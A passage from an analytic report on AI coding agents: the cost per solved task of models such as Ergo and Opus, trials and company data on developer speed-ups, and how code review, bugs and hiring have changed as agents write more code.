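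Dividing each cost by the success rate gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and about $16.50 for Opus. This makes Ergo 7.7 times cheaper, not ten times.

Failures also take up people's time. Suppose a developer has to do every failed task by hand. On 100 tasks, Ergo would cost $141 and leave about 35 failures, while Opus would cost $1,410 and leave about 15. Opus therefore costs about $64 more for each of the 20 failures it avoids. At $80 an hour, that is 48 minutes of a developer's time, so Opus is cheaper if a failed task takes longer than that on average to do by hand.

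A team with reliable tests could give every task to Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. That would cost about $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or $6.30 a task, which is less than half the cost of using Opus alone, and it should solve at least as many tasks. The saving depends on knowing which of Ergo's results are wrong, and on the tasks being fairly short. Ergo solved only 20.5% of Amazon's very long tasks, compared with 60.1% for Opus.

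An independent trial found a smaller price gap. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien describes running both models once on an agent that turns podcast transcripts into episode notes. Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much as Ergo, which cost between $0.21 and $0.35. Both took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo used 23% more output tokens, but its result was 10% shorter and had 20 verified links to Opus's 32. This was a single run and the task wasn't coding, but higher token use has been seen in open-weight models before. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that those of 2025 used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models.

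A $20 subscription still seems to buy more coding work than $20 spent on a low-priced API. Amazon's tasks cost $1.41 each on Ergo, so $20 would pay for 14 a month. FinOps LLM measured usage on ChatGPT Plus worth about $290 a month at API prices, enough to pay for about 40 of Artificial Analysis's tasks on GPT-6 Astra. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is a loose comparison. Companies that pay by the token get no subscription discount, so they have much more to gain from Ergo's low price.

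## Whether AI makes developers faster: trials and company data

Measured time savings from AI are much smaller than most developers believe, and much smaller than might be expected from models that can finish a week of benchmark work. In early 2025, a careful trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Studies of tools from late 2025 and early 2026 mostly point to gains of up to about a fifth. No large experiment has yet compared working with the best models of late 2026 to working without AI.

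### Early experiments with code completion

The first experiments tested code-completion tools. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. Cui and colleagues then ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. The developers who got Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained the most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which summarises this work, reports that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft but only by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

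These results predate agents, and they have weaknesses that later researchers tried to avoid. The models' training data probably included many examples of basic web servers. Counting finished tasks at work is more realistic, but the count can rise without any extra work if developers split large changes into smaller ones.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real work and fixed each task in advance. The 16 participants were open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

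Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow generative AI for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They recorded their own working time, including changes they made after code review, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

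Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. Several of the five were specific to the setting, such as the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before the study, but METR gave participants basic training.

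Another possible reason is that the trial's tasks took an average of two hours, about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon, so the model would probably have failed at many of them.

The trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts on familiar code. It can't show how much today's agents help, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might speed up the same developers.

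### The developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, and METR again decided at random which tasks allowed AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

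With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone does not show that AI saved time.

METR believes the true saving was larger because of selection effects, which distort a result when the people or tasks missing from a study differ from those in it. The argument goes like this:

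1. By late 2025, many developers were using agents and expected them to save a lot of time.
2. More developers therefore refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. The people who expected to lose the most were the likeliest to refuse, so METR lost some of the heaviest users.
3. Those who did join chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which removed tasks where AI might have helped most.
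4. Some developers did not finish tasks that METR had assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. If the missing tasks were slow ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was.

One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If a developer has two such tasks and eight ordinary ones on which AI saves 10%, the average time saving across all ten is 26%. But if the developer submits only the ordinary ones, the trial measures 10%.

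METR also contributed to the problem by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers did other work while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

This argument is weakened by its reliance on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. Someone who held back a task because they expected AI to save 18 hours may have overestimated the saving. METR's account of the direction of the bias is plausible, especially given how much better the models had become, but nobody knows how large the bias is. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" on how much the speed-up has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that recent models cause "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the trial's intervals support.

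In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated that AI saved 6% of time across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the possible tasks and developers were missing from the data and that the missing half resembled the best cases in it, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, but the method can't account for tasks unlike any in the data, such as one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

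### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses a much larger sample from Microsoft. It studies the company's introduction in early 2026 of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a command line. Microsoft did not assign the tools at random, so the researchers had to estimate what the adopters would have done without them.

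They started with engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before. For comparison, they divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and tracked each group's daily output. They fitted a statistical model of how the adopters' output had followed that of the ten groups over the previous 15 months, and used it to predict the adopters' output from January to the end of April.

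The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise. As a check, the researchers reran the method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimated change was −1%, with an interval that included zero.

This comparison controls for anything that affected all of Microsoft, such as holidays, but not for events that affected only the adopters. If the people who tried the tools first were also about to ship a product, the estimated effect of the agents would include some of that work.

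The researchers therefore also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. But an engineer who spends most of a week in meetings or on leave will use the agent less and merge less code, whether or not the agent helps. The researchers also suspect that engineers had easier tasks in heavy-use weeks, and they don't claim that agents caused the whole difference.

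In the same analysis, Copilot CLI raised output by 25% and Claude Code by 11%. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. Microsoft also gave the two tools to different groups of engineers, so the gap is weak evidence that Copilot CLI is better.

Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot for code completion and chat, so the 24% is an extra gain from agents rather than the total effect of AI. It is also based on the number of pull requests, regardless of their size or value.

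### Projects that already used AI editors

Results from open-source projects are less consistent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared GitHub projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, with projects that had not. The study matched projects on earlier activity and main programming language, then compared how each group changed over time.

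The study also separated projects by whether they had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. The 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool made 36% more commits (saved changes to the code) than their matches. The 117 projects that had used AI editors first made only 3% more, and after six months they were making fewer. Code became more complex in both groups.

One explanation is that developers had already got the easy gains from their AI editors. But the second group is small, and its standard error is consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Microsoft's 24% rise is just outside that range, and its engineers used newer models. The best models' time horizons became several times longer between the two studies, so agents may have become useful enough to help developers who already had an AI editor.

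The researchers could identify AI use only from traces that tools leave in a project, such as configuration files, so developers on some projects in the first group may already have been using AI privately.

### More code without as much more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further towards a finished product. They used records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

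After companies adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The increases from older AI assistants were smaller, at 12% and 5%, and could have been due to chance. Chen and Stratton also counted completed projects and resolved issues, which are tasks whose code is already in use. Neither rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues did not get larger either, based on a model's predictions of how long each would take. Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to slower code review.

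This is still consistent with a gain of 5% or 10% in finished work, which would be worth a lot to a large company. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits.

AI companies report far larger increases in code. Anthropic says that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this means for a researcher's total output, using a standard economic model:

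U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the gain in a researcher's total output, g is how much faster AI makes coding, β is coding's share of the work before AI, M is the increase in code (eightfold), and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. When σ is close to 1, these reduce to U = 8^β. If coding was a third of the work, the researcher's output doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. U changes little with σ, from about 1.9 when σ is 0.5 to 2.0 when σ is 2.

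Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that coding was over a third of their work and that each line of merged code is as useful now as it was before AI. Chen and Stratton's results give reason to doubt the second assumption, at least outside AI companies.

### Trials from the second half of 2026

The Microsoft study and the study of 718 companies came out in the summer of 2026, but their data end in April and March, respectively. Two smaller trials followed in the autumn.

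In October, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reported on four engineers at a German company who program industrial robots. On each of two days, the engineers did three tasks with an agent and three without, and on the second day they swapped. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks or work faster, except on one task that required a lot of repetitive code. Their results with the agent were better on the second day, eight weeks later, partly because the researchers had improved its setup.

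Four people are too few to generalise from. The company also had to protect customer confidentiality, so it ran the agent on its own server with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model much weaker than the best ones. Still, the trial shows that programmers in specialised fields may get little from an agent at first, particularly if they have to check a robot's movements by eye and the agent can't see those movements.

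The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, or Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI fine-tuning program run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

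Giving everyone an AI model and the same task avoids the problems of METR's previous trial, because no one has to work by hand or choose which tasks to submit. But this design doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. This was also a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is the kind of goal that an agent can measure and improve by itself.

### Why developers overestimate the time they save

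Developers' own estimates are much higher than these results. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The two answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use an agent to build a chart viewer in 20 minutes that would have taken a day by hand. That is a large speedup, but the researcher might never have built the viewer without AI, and it may add little to the project.

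The respondents also estimated their gain in value a year earlier, in March 2025, at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was finding at the time that AI slowed experts down. The respondents were different people from the trial's developers and did different work, so their estimate may have been right. But a developer who uses AI on a task never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. In that trial, the perceived and measured effects differed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey.

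People also tend to leave out the extra work that falls on others. In the company survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of those who answered said they had dealt with colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The question about hours saved did not cover that time or mental effort. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

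METR tried to replace memory with records. In January 2026, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

The time with AI was the total of all ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message. To estimate the time without AI, a language model read a summary of each transcript and judged how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time with AI.

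METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain. The model usually gave longer times than people did on the 34 estimates used to check it. The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is 2.5 times as much, not four. For one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work they would not otherwise have done.

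The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials had people do one task at a time, so they may miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

### The results on one scale

The table converts each main result into time per task. For studies that counted output, the conversion assumes people worked the same hours and tasks stayed the same size, so 24% more pull requests means 19% less time for each (1 ÷ 1.24 = 0.81). Those rows are rough because agents may well have changed the size of a typical pull request or commit.

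| Study | Tools | Result | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot field experiments | Code completion, before 2025 | 26% more tasks | −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Measured directly | +19% |
| METR, returning developers | Agents and other tools, from August 2025 | Measured directly | −18% |
| METR, new developers | Agents and other tools, from August 2025 | Measured directly | −4% |
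| Agarwal and colleagues, no earlier AI editor | Agents, mostly mid-2025 | 36% more commits | −27% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, earlier AI editor | Agents, mostly mid-2025 | 3% more commits | −3% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, early 2026 | 24% more pull requests | −19% |
| Chen and Stratton | Agents, to March 2026 | 23% more pull requests | −19% |

Several of the agent studies estimate a saving of around a fifth. METR's estimate is probably too low because of its missing tasks, while Microsoft's may be too high if its early adopters were people whose output was about to rise anyway. Agents up to early 2026 probably saved time on a typical coding task, but the average speed-up was probably far smaller than the threefold one developers report. None of these studies shows how much time the models of late 2026 save compared with working by hand, though METR's pilot suggests they save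 more than earlier agents did, at least on work that a computer can check.

According to *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), work on code takes up 30% to 40% of a software project's time, so cutting it by a fifth would shorten the whole project by only 6% to 8%.

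## How the work of software teams has changed

Coding agents have shifted much of a developer's day from writing code to describing what it should do and checking the result. Many teams now produce far more pull requests than they did two years ago. Their capacity to review them has grown more slowly, so more code goes into products with little or no human attention. Researchers disagree about whether the products have got worse.

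### A working day with agents

One engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, built a digital signature service in nine weeks with four AI agents. The bank had planned the job for four people over 18 weeks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineer divided up the work in August and September 2025.

1. One agent, loaded with background on the product, broke the project down into features.
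2. A second agent read all nine of the project's code repositories and drafted specifications. A specification set out the goal, the files the coding agent should expect to change, the tests that had to pass before it could stop, and the things it must not do.
3. The engineer used Copilot to write the business rules and anything customers would see, and checked each piece of code against the specification. The agent Devin wrote the infrastructure and other routine code by itself.
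4. A person tested each finished feature before release.

The engineer's output per hour rose 5.4-fold between the first three weeks, which were mostly spent on setup, and the last three. Part of that rise comes from the bank's scoring system, which gives more points to front-end work. Lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days, probably because features still had to wait for accessibility checks, acceptance testing and handoffs to other teams. This was a single project, and the engineer was also one of the researchers.

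Running several agents at once splits a developer's attention across more tasks. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is based on customer records from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. When teams in those records went from light to heavy AI use, the number of pull requests each developer dealt with per day rose by 67%, and the number of unfinished tasks that nobody had touched for a week rose by 26%. An agent makes a job easy to start, but the developer still has to come back to it, remember what it was for and decide whether the result is good enough.

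In an extreme case, the developer Peter Steinberger described in late 2025 running about 100 Codex agents on one codebase without stopping to read the code. He later joined OpenAI (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding*). Most teams are more cautious. Agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but developers still check code manually to decide what reaches customers (Daws, August 2026, *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*).

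Some of that checking falls on managers. In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes software for planning work, engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. *AI in engineering* (2026), from DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, instead found that developers reported larger savings every quarter. Both results rely on developers' own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's trial. The tools improved over that year, so Atlassian's figure may have dropped more because different people answered, or because their expectations changed, than because AI saved fewer hours.

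### How much code AI writes

Almost every professional developer now uses AI in some form. A 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that over 70% use it daily. Faros reports a lower figure, with 60% using an AI tool each week, probably because its data comes from usage logs rather than a voluntary survey.

Estimates of how much code AI writes vary much more. The highest comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a software company where about 90% of pull requests carried a "created by AI" label by April 2026. The table shows why such figures are hard to compare.

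| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DX, spring 2026 | More than half | Merged code that AI wrote |
| He and colleagues, April 2026 | About 90% | Pull requests that one company labels as AI-made |
| Faros, to March 2026 | 60% | AI-generated code that developers accept |
| Faros, to March 2026 | Under 1% | Pull requests that an agent opens without a person starting the job |

The third row is an acceptance rate, not a share of all code. It used to measure how often developers accepted a suggestion, but agents now apply their changes directly, which raises the rate without a developer deciding anything. The last row differs from the first two because a person still starts nearly every job. If a developer asks Claude Code for a password-reset page and submits the result, the pull request is AI-written but not agent-opened.

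According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the widely quoted claim that AI writes 41% of all code goes back to Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Mostaque took a GitHub figure about Copilot users and applied it to all developers.

These shares don't measure how much faster a team has become. At the company in the second row, developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. If 90% of the 44 were AI-made, developers were writing only about four a month themselves. AI had mostly taken over work that people used to do by hand, and total output had roughly doubled, not grown tenfold. The shares also leave out the time people spend writing specifications and rejecting bad attempts, and they count code that somebody deletes a month later.

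### Why faster coding may not mean faster delivery

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

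Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a feature, with 30 on writing code, 20 on review and 50 on everything else, such as working out what customers need. If an agent makes writing the code three times as fast, that part takes 10 hours and the whole feature takes 80, which is 1.25 times as fast overall.

Review might take 50% longer because there is more code and nobody on the team wrote it. Review time would then rise from 20 hours to 30, the job would take 90 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.11. If review time doubled, the job would take 100 hours again, with no speed-up. Even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would leave 70 hours of other work, for a speed-up of 1.43.

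Thirty percent is a realistic share for coding, since the consultancy Bain estimates that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. Over that range, coding three times as fast would make the whole job 1.20 to 1.30 times as fast, not counting any extra review.

The law treats the rest of the job as fixed, so it underestimates the speedup if agents also help with debugging, reading documentation or the review itself. But it can also overestimate the speedup for a team, because it adds up hours without accounting for queues. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week. If agents raise the number of new ones from 100 to 150, the team still merges 100 and the queue grows by 50 a week. After a month, a new pull request waits two weeks for review. The team could move people from writing to reviewing, since the agents have freed up their time,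 but only those who know the relevant part of the codebase can review it well.

### The company that told its engineers to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on tokens. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company shared the data but took no part in the analysis.

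Output barely changed when the email went out, and roughly doubled only in the tenth month. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, the total gain was about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling in output came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It may have been due to AI, for instance to better models that everyone had by then, or to something else. The researchers therefore put AI's effect between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

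The true gain could be smaller than the lower figure. Two alternative methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, found average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive people use the tools more.

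The gain was expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, several times the $150 to $250 that Anthropic gives as typical. The April spending works out to about $19 per pull request, excluding salaries.

Engineers don't appear to have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests that added features rose 2.1-fold and the number that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the fixes repaired mistakes that agents had made. They also had no measure of how much the extra code was worth to customers. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 companies, described in the previous section, found more code but no significant rise in finished projects.

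### What happened to code review there

The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table shows how the company coped.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
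| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew, to 3.1 times the old total. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. The number that got a written comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comment doubled. Each reviewer seems to have done a roughly fixed amount of careful reading, so most of the extra code was not read carefully.

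AI-made pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and in the two weeks after merging AI-made code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These measures are crude. Both would miss a password reset page that reveals to strangers who the company's customers are, unless somebody noticed the flaw within two weeks. The researchers had no data on outages or on how easy the code will be to maintain.

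### Faros and DORA on bugs and outages

Faros has data on outages, and its findings are much worse. Its sample covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, it compares the two quarters with the least AI use with the two that had the most.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
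| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an agent | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

An incident is a failure in software that customers are using. The last figure, the 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is the one people quote, but it doesn't fit with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, which would still be serious. For them to rise by 243%, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half. The rows may describe different companies, because Faros reports any measure that it has for at least six companies. It's also possible that a few teams with very few pull requests raised the average.

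The study also has no comparison group. A team's heaviest AI use usually comes at the end of the two-year period, so the effects attributed to AI include those of everything else that changed in that time, such as layoffs, reorganisations and customer growth. Faros doesn't give the starting level for unreviewed changes. If 10% went unreviewed before, a 31% rise would bring that to about 13% at most.

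DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year. In 2024 it found that AI adoption was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. By mid-2025 adoption was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable software. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams under pressure improve speed first and stability later.

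DORA's latest publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), adds little evidence about this year's agents. It combines the 2025 survey with a financial model for estimating the return on AI spending, according to RDEL's *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments*. The DORA report's central idea, that AI magnifies the strengths of good teams and the dysfunction of bad ones, comes from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

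Faros disputes that idea. Its data show the same deterioration in companies that had excellent engineering practices before AI as in those that didn't, and it argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive long before the bugs turn up. That is plausible, but Faros can't show that AI caused the bugs. The two agree that heavier AI use goes with more output and less stable software, and this finding is more credible because their weaknesses differ. The mandate study found no such decline, but it looked at a company with unusually good conditions and had no data on incidents.

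More recent data suggest that part of the problem is easing. CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code for other companies, analysed over 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the success rate on main branches (the shared versions of codebases) had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were fixing broken main branches sooner. But activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams weren't delivering any faster.

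### Whether the remedies work

Companies that sell developer tools tend to identify bottlenecks that their own products address. CircleCI recommends better automated testing. In *The State of AI-Native Software Delivery 2026* (2026), Encore, which sells infrastructure software, calls infrastructure the new bottleneck. The evidence for the four most common remedies is weaker than their popularity suggests.

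**AI code review** has spread fastest. Agents review a quarter of pull requests in Faros' sample, up from none in its previous one. At the mandate company, AI review replaced much of the human review, and the share of reversed changes stayed flat. The AI reviewers may have done the job adequately, or reversals may be too crude a measure to show what they missed. Michels and colleagues conclude that models are reliable at generating code but weak at finding faults, which makes them poorly suited to review. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which also suggests they are poorly suited to it.

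Skilled people can get more out of AI review. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used download tool curl, credits AI with finding deep security flaws that no earlier tool had caught. But he ended curl's rewards for reporting flaws because of a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports. Thorough AI review can also be expensive. Three developers on the OpenClaw project had about 100 Codex agents review every pull request, issue and commit, which cost $1.3 million in thirty days. None of these cases is a randomised trial of AI review, which would be needed to measure how many bugs it catches.

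**Smaller changes** are easier to read and undo, but the average pull request in Faros' sample grew by 51%. Faros recommends limiting their size, though it has not yet examined whether large changes account for the extra bugs.

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects that make software for running AI models, grew very fast but kept their changes small. Merged pull requests rose from 38 to 797 a month in vLLM and from 42 to 743 in SGLang, while the median size stayed at about 20 added lines. Half of vLLM's pull requests still merged within about a day, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*.

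Most of that growth came from new people. In 2023, vLLM had at most 38 contributors in an average month, since a person needs at least one merged pull request to count. More recently it averaged 274, at least seven times as many. Output per person therefore tripled at most, and without a comparison group it isn't possible to tell how much of that increase came from AI or from small changes.

**Stronger automated tests** have the best support. At Itaú, the agents' code could not move forward until tests covered 90% of it. Users and testers found one defect after validation and none after release. The same agents wrote the code and the tests, though, so a misunderstanding could easily have affected both. CircleCI's data show teams running more checks per change while their success rates improve, but this doesn't prove that the checks are the reason. After AI helped Spotify more than double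 the number of changes it merges each month, the company changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to roll back faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Quick rollback matters more when people read less of the code beforehand.

Faros advises having people review only the code that affects security or customers and having agents check the rest. Itaú's engineer worked this way, and the company with the mandate began approving some pull requests automatically near the end of the study, which shortened the wait for many of them. There is no comparison of defect rates between the code people read and the code they skipped, so teams have to guess which code is low-risk, and even an email template can leak a reset link.

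### New projects, old codebases and AI companies

Several independent datasets now show daily AI use, more pull requests and longer review queues at ordinary companies. The largest changes are concentrated in far fewer teams and projects. CircleCI's annual data show average throughput up 59% in a year, with the gains heavily concentrated in the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. The twentyfold growth of vLLM and SGLang happened in young projects at the centre of the AI boom, which would have grown quickly with any tools.

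AI seems to help much more on new code than on old code. At the company with the mandate, it raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain might have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Michels and colleagues suggest that this difference explains much of the disagreement between studies, because the real gains on new code shrink or reverse on mature codebases. METR's early-2025 trial fits that pattern, since experts working on large, old projects were slower with AI. The explanation is still a conjecture, because none of the studies Michels and colleagues reviewed was designed to test it.

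Open-source projects adopted coding agents slowly at first. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects that had received pull requests from Copilot, Codex or Claude Code between May and July 2025. The typical project got one or two of these pull requests in three months, and usually a single person oversaw each one. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors were involved. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a starting point and don't describe late 2026.

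### Hiring

Much less is known about how AI tools affect developers' jobs. In 2025 Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt AI tools. These announcements by managers don't show how many developers either company went on to employ.

The Itaú project took one person nine weeks instead of 72 person-weeks, a saving of more than 85%. If that were typical, the bank would need far fewer developers for the same work. But Vilas Boas and colleagues stress that the project depended on an engineer with four years' experience of the bank's systems, who could spot problems that a full team would have caught. A company that stopped hiring beginners would eventually run out of engineers with that experience.

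At the mandate company, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer grew 2.1-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had gone back to coding, since managers had the largest gains from AI. In this case at least, a company whose output per developer doubled did not respond by cutting the number of people writing software.

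Amdahl's law suggests why large job cuts would be hard to justify on productivity grounds alone. In the 100-hour example, the agent saves 10 hours after accounting for the extra review, so nine people could do the work of ten. That would eliminate one job in ten only if the company wanted no more software than before.

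## Whether AI can build a whole application that nobody reviews

AI can build a small web application from a one-page description in under an hour, and most of its features will work. As of December 2026, the best model passes about 84% of the tests on such applications. That is good enough for many prototypes, but a service that holds customers' data has to meet a much higher standard, because one faulty feature can expose everyone's data. The main application-building benchmarks also don't test security.

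### What counts as unreviewed

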